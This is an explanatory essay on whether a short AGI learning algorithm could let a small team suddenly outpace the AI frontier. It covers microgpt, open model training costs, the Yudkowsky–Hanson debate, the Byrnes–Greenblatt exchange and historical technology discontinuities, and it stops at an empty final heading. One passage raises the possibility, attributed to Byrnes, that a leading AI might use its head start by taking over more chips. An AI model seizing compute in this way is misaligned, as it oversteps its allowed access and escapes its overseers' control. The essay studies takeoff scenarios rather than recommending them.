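# Could a Short Program for General Intelligence Let a Small Team Make a Sudden Leap in AI?

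## What would a short program for general intelligence contain, and what would it leave out?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. Some researchers think the core of such a system, its learning procedure, would take only a few thousand lines of code, or perhaps a few tens of thousands. If so, a handful of people might find that procedure, train a system on modest hardware and overtake much larger companies. Whether this is plausible depends partly on what those lines cover, because a working AI system includes much more than its program.

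Most of today's strongest systems are language models, which learn by predicting text. The learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system improves from data or experience. Its code usually uses libraries, which are general-purpose software for doing routine mathematics and running the chips. Training data is what the system learns from. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run the system, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever abilities the model ends up with. Code length is the number of lines needed to write the learning algorithm alone, without the data, weights or libraries.

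### How a language model learns

In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote out the entire training process of a language model in 200 lines of Python, with no libraries. The program learns to invent first names.

The program trains on a list of about 32,000 real names. It turns each letter into a number, or token, and adds one more token to mark where a name begins and ends, which makes 27 possible tokens. The weights start as 4,192 random numbers. At each step the program runs one name through a Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. Each position in the text first gathers information from earlier positions (the "attention" part), then processes that information separately from the other positions. The output is a probability for every possible next token.

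The program then scores the prediction with a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that guesses evenly among 27 tokens has a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3. Backpropagation then works backwards through the arithmetic to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. If a weight has a gradient of 4, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004, so the program lowers the weight a little. It adjusts every weight this way, then moves on to the next name. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls to about 2.37. That is roughly as good as guessing evenly among 11 tokens instead of 27, and the model produces names like "kamon" and "karai".

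Karpathy considers these 200 lines the whole algorithm and says that "everything else is just efficiency." This seems right about the ideas, but efficiency is an enormous part of the work. The script handles one number at a time, while a library such as PyTorch does the same math on millions in parallel. It's reasonable to leave libraries out of code length because they are free to download and add speed without adding any idea about how to learn.

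Line counts depend a lot on what else the code has to do. An earlier Karpathy program, nanochat, runs to about 8,000 lines even though it uses PyTorch, because it also includes code for running the finished model and a web page for chatting with it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that about $100 rents eight Nvidia H100 chips for four hours, which is enough to train a model that can barely hold a conversation. Twelve hours of training produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

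After this kind of training, a model only continues documents. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations, which needs no new algorithm. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers and adjust its weights toward the ones that scored well. The scoring code can be short too, but someone has to supply the tasks, the simulated workplaces and the checks on the answers, and these are more like data than code.

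### The same algorithm at full size

Large models are usually difficult to measure in the same way, because companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rarely publish the rest. In August 2026 the browser maker Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

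One exception came that November, when a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six models with their training logs, code and pre-training data, and documented them in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest is a good comparison for Karpathy's script.

| | microgpt | Largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 lines | 17 repositories, shared by all six models |
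| Text used in main training run | 1,000 names | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Weights | 4,192 | 379 billion (a 758 GB download) |
| Compute, estimated | 2 × 10⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The compute figures come from a rule of thumb. For each token, each weight in use requires about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more during backpropagation. The K2-Horizon model routes each token through a small part of its network, using only about 23.6 billion weights at a time. Six operations × 23.6 billion weights × 15.1 trillion tokens comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total excludes 1.9 trillion tokens of training on longer documents and all preliminary experiments. The same rule applied to microgpt, which trains on 1,000 names at about seven tokens each, gives a figure about 10¹⁶ times smaller.

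The difference in file size is smaller, but still large. The 200-line script is around ten kilobytes, and the large model's weights are something like 75 million times bigger. Somebody could memorize the script, but would need a few hard drives to store the large model and its training data, since the pre-training text that the team released for all six models comes to 21.6 terabytes.

Other open-weight models are even larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used for any given token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the same rule. It is also a Transformer, although DeepSeek's engineers changed how attention works, how layers connect and how training updates the weights.

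Even if the algorithm fits in 200 lines, the 17 repositories also hold code that improves it, and much of the rest prepares data, tests the models or keeps a large cluster of chips running. The training logs behind *K2-Horizon* show why keeping the cluster running matters. Near step 199,555 of one phase, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy) at step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place. The run got past it only after they went back to step 196,000, and new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. They wound this model back 40 times during pre-training. Code length doesn't measure any of this work, and a team with a new algorithm would probably have troubles of its own.

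Data may matter even more than code. In the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 (a late-2024 model), the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell enormously. A writer for the research group Epoch AI points out that the two models' algorithms don't look very different, and suggests that most of the gain came from better data, meaning cleaner text, better mixtures, and synthetic text aimed at the skills developers wanted. The K2-Horizon team, for example, used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training. The Epoch AI writer is unsure that the numbers add up, but if the suggestion is even partly right, a description of the learning algorithm leaves out much of what made recent models good.

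### Why the missing algorithm might be short

People who talk about a short program for general intelligence usually mean an undiscovered algorithm that would learn more like a person does. There are a few reasons to expect it to be short, and the most popular one starts from the human genome.

A human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has up to 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Even at one byte per connection, a list of them would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. So the genome can't list the brain's connections and must contain something closer to building instructions and learning rules. Experience then supplies most of the detail, much as training sets the weights of a model.

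John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, estimated in a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, that the brain's share of our DNA is about 40 megabytes, and not tightly coded. This is a loose limit, since 40 megabytes is a million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Getting down to thousands of lines requires assuming that most of this DNA deals with growing and maintaining cells, or is redundant, and that the part describing how to learn is small. This is plausible, but we can't infer it from the size of the genome.

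The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning, and has a similar layered structure almost everywhere. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every patch of it performs the same basic operation on different inputs. If he was right, one general procedure would be enough for sight, speech and mathematics, without a separate program for each. The uniformity is only approximate, because patches differ in their cells and in the thickness of their layers. The cortex also works with older, much less regular structures, such as those behind hunger and fear, and copying human learning ability might require some of those as well.

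The last reason is that today's methods are already short, as the 200 lines show. Carmack made the same point about GPT-3 (a language model), Imagen (an image generator) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins): each took only thousands of lines of code, not counting the underlying frameworks. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, lists a counterargument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Perhaps current deep learning techniques are already the simple algorithm, and what remains is more hardware and some adjustment. In that case intelligence would be simple, but there would be no missing program for a small group to find.

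Practitioners can only guess how long a program for general intelligence would be. Carmack guessed "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. The Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 to 30 million lines.

### Small teams, the frontier and sudden leaps

A small team here means up to a few dozen people with at most a few hundred AI chips of their own. An Nvidia H200, the chip that the K2-Horizon team used, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at best, and might average 40% of that in a large training run. At this rate, 300 of them would need more than six months for the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated above. At the rental price that Willison quoted for the similar H100, about $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost a little over $4 million. The final training run of a good open-weight model could therefore be within reach of a small team with rich backers, although this estimate leaves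 out the experiments, the data work and the failed attempts.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date and the laboratories that build them. On September 1, 2026, the four best models on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were closed, meaning that their owners kept the weights private. The next four were open-weight. Mozilla put the open models about four months behind, and DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that its model trailed the frontier by three to six months. A small team that wanted to leap ahead would have to pass both the closed laboratories and the others close behind them.

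AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity, or sudden leap, by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one suddenly gained 250, that would be a five-year discontinuity. In 2007, one advance in computer chess equaled a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

When something improves by a multiple each year, the same idea applies to the multiples. If costs usually fall threefold a year, one advance that cuts them ninefold is worth two years. The same jump therefore counts for less in a fast-moving field such as AI. The measure also takes some judgment, since somebody has to choose what to track and how to extend the old trend. And it breaks down for firsts. The first scooter of a new brand took the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as an infinite number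 of years of progress even though it was not an important advance. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and looks for jumps in things that people were already trying to improve.

The length of a program does not by itself show how hard the method is to find or how much computation it takes to run. Karpathy's script uses nothing more advanced than arithmetic, logarithms and random numbers, and a programmer in the 1980s could have typed it in, but nobody published the Transformer until 2017. The same basic algorithm can run for a minute on a laptop or use 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on what one wants from it.

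## Why do some researchers expect a small team to make a sudden leap?

A short program for general intelligence would not be enough to put a small team ahead of everyone else. Several other things have to go right too, and the argument is easier to judge as five steps:

1. The missing learning method is short.
2. A few people can find it.
3. Training a system with it is cheap.
4. It needs nothing else that is scarce, such as private data or rare skills.
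5. Whoever finds it gets far ahead before anyone else copies it.

A failure at any step makes a leap by a small team less likely. If training is expensive, a large laboratory might use the team's idea first. If the method needs rare data, the people who own the data have the advantage. If rivals can copy the method within a few weeks, AI as a whole jumps ahead, but the team doesn't keep much of a lead. A long method would weaken the case less, since one person can write a long program, but many groups would then probably find parts of it, and progress would come in smaller steps.

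Small doubts about each step also add up. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). At 60% per step, the total is about 8%. Cheap training also supports one step of the argument but weakens another. A few people with cheap chips can run many experiments, so they are more likely to find the method, but anyone who wants to copy them can afford the same chips.

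### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in New York in 2011.

Yudkowsky expected that at some point one AI system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He called this jump "FOOM", and in 2011 he described it as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team, much like the AI projects of the time, combines a few deep insights with other scientists' published work and builds an AI smart enough to rewrite its own code. Each improvement then makes the AI better at finding the next one.

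One of his reasons was human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have fairly similar brains, and evolution had only a few million years to produce the difference, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a modest change in brain design can do that much, perhaps a modest change in a program can too.

Hanson thought that intelligence was mostly content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and small tricks. He praised Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because Lenat took the need for content seriously. He also argued from economics that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people, and that firms end up selling or leaking the improvements they make. Early in the 2008 exchange, he asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that claimed its tools were so good at improving one another that it would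 soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Most investors would doubt this, and he thought a self-improving AI in a basement deserved similar doubts.

They also disagreed about how easily AI projects could use each other's work. Yudkowsky thought different designs would make this hard, so a leader could stay ahead. Hanson expected projects to share and trade, which would keep them closer together.

In 2023 a blogger writing as 1a3orn reviewed the predictions that could already be checked and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, but Hanson was closer on how much AI projects would gain from each other's work. Today's language models partly support both men's views on whether intelligence depends more on content or insight. Their learning algorithm is short, as Yudkowsky expected. But they need trillions of words of human knowledge, which is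 closer to Hanson's view, although nobody entered that knowledge by hand.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, later cited Yudkowsky's expectation of a small group rather than a large industry as a mark against his judgment. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated how much this should count against the sudden view in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay in which Steven Byrnes defends much of Yudkowsky's scenario. On the gradual view, massive investment in AI should come before the most powerful systems, while the sudden view implies almost nothing about investment. Since the investment did come, Greenblatt thinks the evidence favors the gradual view by about two to one. That would move someone from 50% confidence in a sudden leap to 33%, but someone at 90% would only fall to about 82%. A shift of this size seems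 about right, since nobody has found the missing program yet and the leap remains untested.

### Byrnes's version: one graphics card

Byrnes trained as a physicist and now works on the safety of future AI that learns the way a brain does. His premise is that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning able to figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and companies are making up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. In 2025 he guessed that somebody would find a kind of AI that has this core in 5 to 25 years, though he said nobody really knows.

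His main evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex and the small size of the genome. He adds that 8 billion people share basically one brain design, and that nobody has to redesign it before one of them takes up industrial design or learns to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot. An AI that learned this way wouldn't need a separate research project for each new job. This matters a lot for the claim that a small team would have every scarce resource it needs, because the expert data and simulated workplaces that companies now buy for language models are a large part of what a small team can't afford.

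One objection is that someone should already have found a method so simple and valuable. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they became possible, though he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to settle despite a $1 million prize, and points out that a proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to find.

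AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof doesn't weaken his point about hidden solutions, since the problem had been open since 1859. But it casts some doubt on his expectation that language models would help with the search for the new method only as programming tools and search engines do. AI did far more than that on the problem he picked.

He guesses that an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming card, both to run and to train from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a hundredth of what the largest K2-Horizon model used. Training on one card might take many months, so he expects researchers to use about ten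 H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $10,000.

These numbers come from his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and the essay doesn't defend them. If he's wrong by a factor of 1,000, his AI would need as much compute as GPT-4 did.

Byrnes then estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the point where the new kind of AI seems irrelevant to the point where it is superintelligent. The upper end is something like 15 people working for two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in that scenario, presumably including the work of AI copies.

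The 0 to 30 person-years don't include inventing the method, which he thinks will be hard. The count starts when the new AI first does something impressive, such as helping with AI research, opening up a big new market, or just being visibly intelligent in a way that language models are not. He expects that shortly before then, the method will look like probabilistic programming does today. That style of software, used for reasoning under uncertainty, has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most people ignore it.

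He expects the stretch to take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly none if a single training run passes both points in the same week. He doesn't expect the team to release a product in between. Training would be so cheap that the team wouldn't need customers to pay for more chips, and any engineer preparing a release could be improving the system instead. So outsiders might not notice until it was too late to catch up.

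That explains a sudden jump better than it explains a lasting lead. Byrnes expects the key ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly, so other teams could read the same papers and buy the same cheap chips. He thinks the leap would be even faster if word got out. The easier the last steps are, the less time rivals would need to complete them. To stay ahead, a team would have to keep the last few ideas to itself, or its AI would have to use its head start almost immediately, for example by taking over more chips. Byrnes considers the second quite possible.

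### Why the last stretch might be quick

Yudkowsky's AI leaps ahead by rewriting its own code, but Byrnes doesn't need that. He uses a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimization power will rise even faster once AIs join the research. Byrnes thinks the right method would have low recalcitrance, so progress would be fast even with a constant number of people. If 20 person-years of work remain, ten people could finish it in two years without the AI's help.

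Self-improvement could still happen, but he thinks it would only shorten the end of a process that was already short. In his view, an AI that excels at AI research would already excel at most other things, because both depend on the same general ability. People could then run it faster, make it larger, or run a million copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes's main comparison is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. A system that learns from human writing gets a great deal of human knowledge quickly but, he thinks, has trouble going much further. AlphaZero started from random moves. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more. Byrnes expects the same of a brain-like AI. By the time it can use language and do useful intellectual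 work that language models can't, it would already have solved nearly everything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent.

Byrnes also asks what could slow such a leap. If the new AI can already do impressive work but isn't superintelligent after hundreds of person-years of further research, something specific must be holding it back that didn't hold it back earlier. He can't think of anything that fits. If researchers did get stuck, he says, they could look through the roughly 100,000 neuroscience papers on details of the brain, which would be much more useful once somebody understood the overall design.

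### The replies

Greenblatt replied that the obstacle could simply be inefficiency. He thinks that to match top human experts, the first working version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take time. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In that case the method might still be simple, but the people with the most chips would be the first to benefit much from it.

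This may be the most important disagreement for a small team. Byrnes expects researchers to make the method efficient early, while it's still obscure, because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment. But if a crude version worked at all, a company that already owned 100,000 chips could run it without that wait. The company would have to notice the method and believe in it enough to try, but large companies now have a lot of money for experiments.

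Greenblatt also questioned AlphaZero as a guide, since programs took many years to get through the range of human ability at chess and Go, and got quite far with human knowledge before self-play overtook it. He then looked at a single training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, its Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, rose from about 2,400, or roughly the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. That rise took less than a threefold increase in compute, which seems to support Byrnes's view.

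But Greenblatt thinks that comparing two moments in one run exaggerates the speed, partly because the team picked settings that suited the end of the run. He estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute if a system were designed for each level. For the ten-chip run above, that would mean 300 to 3,000 chips for two weeks, at a cost of about $300,000 to $3 million. A small team could just about afford the low end. If human-level AI is as cheap as Byrnes thinks, this isn't a big obstacle. But if the human-level run already fills a large data center, needing 30 times more compute is a very serious problem.

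Another commenter argued that because natural selection builds brains through small changes that must each be useful by themselves, the brain's learning method might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard for researchers to find. An AI with only a few of them might be very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. A different reader pointed out that the order matters, because evolution had to build something that worked at every stage, while a person who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

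Byrnes answered that he didn't need to deny the 20 innovations. He claims only that an AI missing some of them won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do. This is consistent, but it makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years easier to defend partly by having it cover less of the work. If the estimate starts when an AI does something that no existing AI can do, every improvement in language models moves that start later.

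Greenblatt also thought developers would mix the new method with imitation of human text, since people would want useful results early. That would make the jump more gradual and help whoever already had good language models. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would work. He imagines a student whose brain makes her repeat whatever she hears, even when she doesn't understand it, and says this would slow her learning. Greenblatt answered that language models learn much more from human text than how to repeat it, and that a new system could too.

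In the end Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had powerful AI. This scenario is much stricter than Byrnes's, which allows two years. Greenblatt gave a higher chance, about 10%, to a less restrictive scenario in which a group of any size makes a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

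Their exchange made Byrnes wonder what had improved language models, and he published his answer, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, in February 2026. He estimated that changes to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance between model size and data, had cut training compute by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He thought most of the other gains came from better data, from fitting the software to particular chips, and from new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. If he is right, people get close to the best version of a learning method fairly quickly, so a new method wouldn't need decades of small improvements.

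Other researchers report much larger gains, and he says that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison is not strong evidence either way. A factor of ten also matters more to a small team than to a large one. A company with 100,000 chips can still use a method that wastes 90% of them, but a team with 100 chips would be left with the equivalent of ten.

### Will language models get there first?

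If language models become superintelligent before anyone finds the missing program, most of this argument no longer matters. Byrnes (2026) defended part of his premise in July in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He accepts that reinforcement learning makes the models much better, but thinks most of their ability still comes from imitating human text.

Byrnes explains this with a made-up example. Suppose a model with random weights has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task. Learning from text might raise that to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning might raise it to 90%. Learning from text would then have doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times. The last 10 doublings turn a useless tool into a very useful one, but by this measure nearly all the progress came from learning from text. Some experiments point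 the same way, because models without reinforcement learning solved many of the same problems as models with it when researchers gave them about 1,000 tries. Byrnes warns that these experiments used older open models.

In the replies he said that language models lack a certain kind of "figuring things out" that humans can do, especially over long periods, and that they will never have it. He gave this as an opinion without defending it, and admitted that it is hard to turn into predictions. He is confident that language models won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, but that can't be checked in the next few years. In 2025 he had made a prediction that could be tested sooner, that language models would never start a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

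Commenters asked about mathematics, where AI had begun to solve well-known open problems. Byrnes replied that mathematicians could understand the results quickly using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with a teenager who spends years learning advanced mathematics and ends up writing notes that her younger self couldn't have understood. He also pointed out that AlphaZero passed centuries of human knowledge about chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, and said that reinforcement learning on language models was not doing anything like that, "at least not today".

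Results since then have been harder to dismiss. In September, the mathematician Baker (2026) reported news of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. He called the change in how people do mathematical research "seismic and irreversible". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

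Byrnes could object that AI found these proofs by combining ideas that humans already had. That may be true, but finding a new learning algorithm might be the same kind of task. He thinks the core of intelligence is simple and that the brain already uses it, so a machine wouldn't have to build a whole new science to find it. It might only have to combine what people already know about brains and computers in a way that nobody has tried. If AI can do this in mathematics, it's hard to see why it could never do it in machine learning.

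Some evidence suggests that progress is uneven. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, compared public records in August for *How much has discovery accelerated?* It found that discovery had sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but had not changed dramatically for optimizations. Finding a better learning method is probably most like finding an optimization. But the mathematical comparison already looks out of date, and METR noted that laboratories may be making discoveries they don't publish.

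Byrnes says he might not care even if language models did find the new method, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards, but it matters a lot for a small team. The laboratories with the best models and the most chips are more likely to succeed if the search depends on running thousands of AI researchers at once. If a few people with a subscription to a good model can do it, the same tools might help them compete, though they would also help everyone else looking for the method.

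## Do simple inventions usually cause sudden leaps?

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect a short method to produce a big jump. AI Impacts calls this kind of reasoning the "one algorithm" argument. A simple technology takes few steps to discover, perhaps only one, so if it is also very valuable, each step must add a lot of value. A complicated technology like a car has thousands of parts that people can improve separately, so its value grows in small steps.

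The counterargument is that people have invented many simple things, yet sudden leaps in technology are rare. Even if simple inventions cause more leaps than complicated ones do, most of them probably cause none. Intelligence could be an exception if it were simpler, for its value, than any earlier invention, but that claim needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts didn't know of one. The group said it would find the argument for a sudden leap compelling if it learned both that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions and that very simple inventions do tend to cause leaps, which earlier searches had missed.

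The genome and the cortex are at least some evidence that intelligence is simple. Whether simple inventions tend to cause sudden leaps is a historical question, and the same group has counted many of the past cases.

### A study of 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) began with inventions that looked as if they might have caused a jump. The researchers found these through their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. For each invention they picked something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives, book production and deaths from syphilis.

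The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a jump to 800 now is a 95-year jump (100 years of progress minus the five that passed). They counted any jump of more than ten years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) writes that she also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, since a record far from a messy trend isn't very surprising.

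Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In total, 63 events caused 88 such jumps. Only ten events caused a clear jump worth more than a century of progress.

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained one of these very large, clear jumps. That share is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed jumpy. Averaged over the years each trend covers, the rate was about 0.1% a year, which would give a 2.5% chance over 25 years, the far end of Byrnes's forecast. That figure could also be too low, because some of the trends go back thousands of years with very little data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

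One reader of a later debate on the subject tried a more random sample of 50 technologies. Judging from their general histories, without measuring any trends, the reader marked 12 (24%) as plausibly having had a big jump. But that figure covers jumps at any point in a technology's history. The argument about AI depends on a jump at a particular point, when AI becomes general, which should be less likely.

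The study's thresholds also fit AI poorly, because AI improves much faster than bridges do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a ten-year jump would be a 59,000-fold saving (3¹⁰). At this rate, the thousandfold saving that Byrnes expects over the language models of 2022 equals a little over six years of progress. His AI would also be much more capable than those models, so the full jump would be larger. Still, a leap could transform AI without standing out among the leaps in this study.

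### The ten largest jumps

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 meters | more than 1,000 | The Egyptian state |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cyrus Field, a businessman, and his investors |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size, to about five times the weight of any earlier ship | about 400 | Isambard Kingdom Brunel, an engineer |
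| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field again, with a new company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height of a projectile, from about 1 to 25 miles | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, to about four times that of the fastest liner | 351 | Two airmen in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 | A public authority in New York and New Jersey |
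| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | about 7,000 | The Manhattan Project, at $23 billion in 2018 dollars |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | The Soviet missile program |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 | A few university physicists |

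Half of these were government projects, and most of the others needed a lot of money. The telegraph cables come closer to a simple idea, since telegraphs already worked on land and Field wanted a longer wire. But laying one across the Atlantic took five attempts. On one, the cable broke after more than a thousand miles, and Field had to form a new company before trying again. Grace thinks his persistence might have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. That is some evidence that one determined person can make a difference, but Field still needed investors and very large ships.

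The superconductor is the only one of the ten that looks much like the missing program. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers at an IBM laboratory in Zurich found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. The following year a few physicists in Texas and Alabama changed the ingredients and passed 90 kelvin. The recipe was short, the equipment was affordable and nearly everyone in the field had been looking elsewhere. But other laboratories could mix ceramics too, and by 1988 they had raised the record to about 125 kelvin. The group that made the biggest jump held the record for only about a year, while the whole field advanced rapidly.

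Sharp changes in the rate of progress often came with a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the change and 5.7 kelvin a year after it. If a new learning method followed this pattern, its discovery would start a period of fast progress that other teams could join.

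Some of the ten jumps were in things that few people needed. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could hit a city but nothing smaller. Trends in product features, such as size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the other trends. So it's probably easier to leap ahead on one narrow measure of AI than on everything that people would pay an AI to do. The size of a jump also depends on how the earlier trend is extended. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* is based on the assumption that ship sizes were growing in the usual way, but naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and extending that curve would shrink the jump to 11 or 13 years.

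The 1919 flight caused a jump for a different reason. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed the fastest liners would reach in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes didn't have the range, so for 16 years they got faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When a plane finally made the crossing, the record jumped by all those years of gradual improvement at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

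This is probably the best historical support for Byrnes's scenario, in which a method improves in obscurity until it crosses some threshold and is suddenly better than everything else. But this pattern doesn't depend on the method being simple, and anyone following the work would have some warning.

### Simple inventions without a leap

Many famous inventions had little visible effect on the data. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a fairly simple machine from 1793 that pulls seeds out of cotton, is perhaps the best example. It may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are doubtful, and two obscure earlier gins look like much bigger jumps. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

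Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in syphilis deaths. An earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though the treatment was much more unpleasant. The printing press didn't produce a clear jump in the number of books either, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips, was slower and less reliable than the existing kind when engineers invented it in 1959. The amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate.

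In most of these cases, people already had something slightly worse that did the same job, and the first version of the invention wasn't very good. The same could easily happen with a new learning method, because language models already do a lot of useful work. But nobody rated how simple the invention behind each of the 38 trends was, and Grace lists it as an open question whether jumps come from insights more often than from steady work on known methods. So we can't tell from the study whether simple inventions cause more leaps than complicated ones, though it does suggest that any one invention is unlikely to cause a leap.

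### Do crowded fields leave big ideas lying around?

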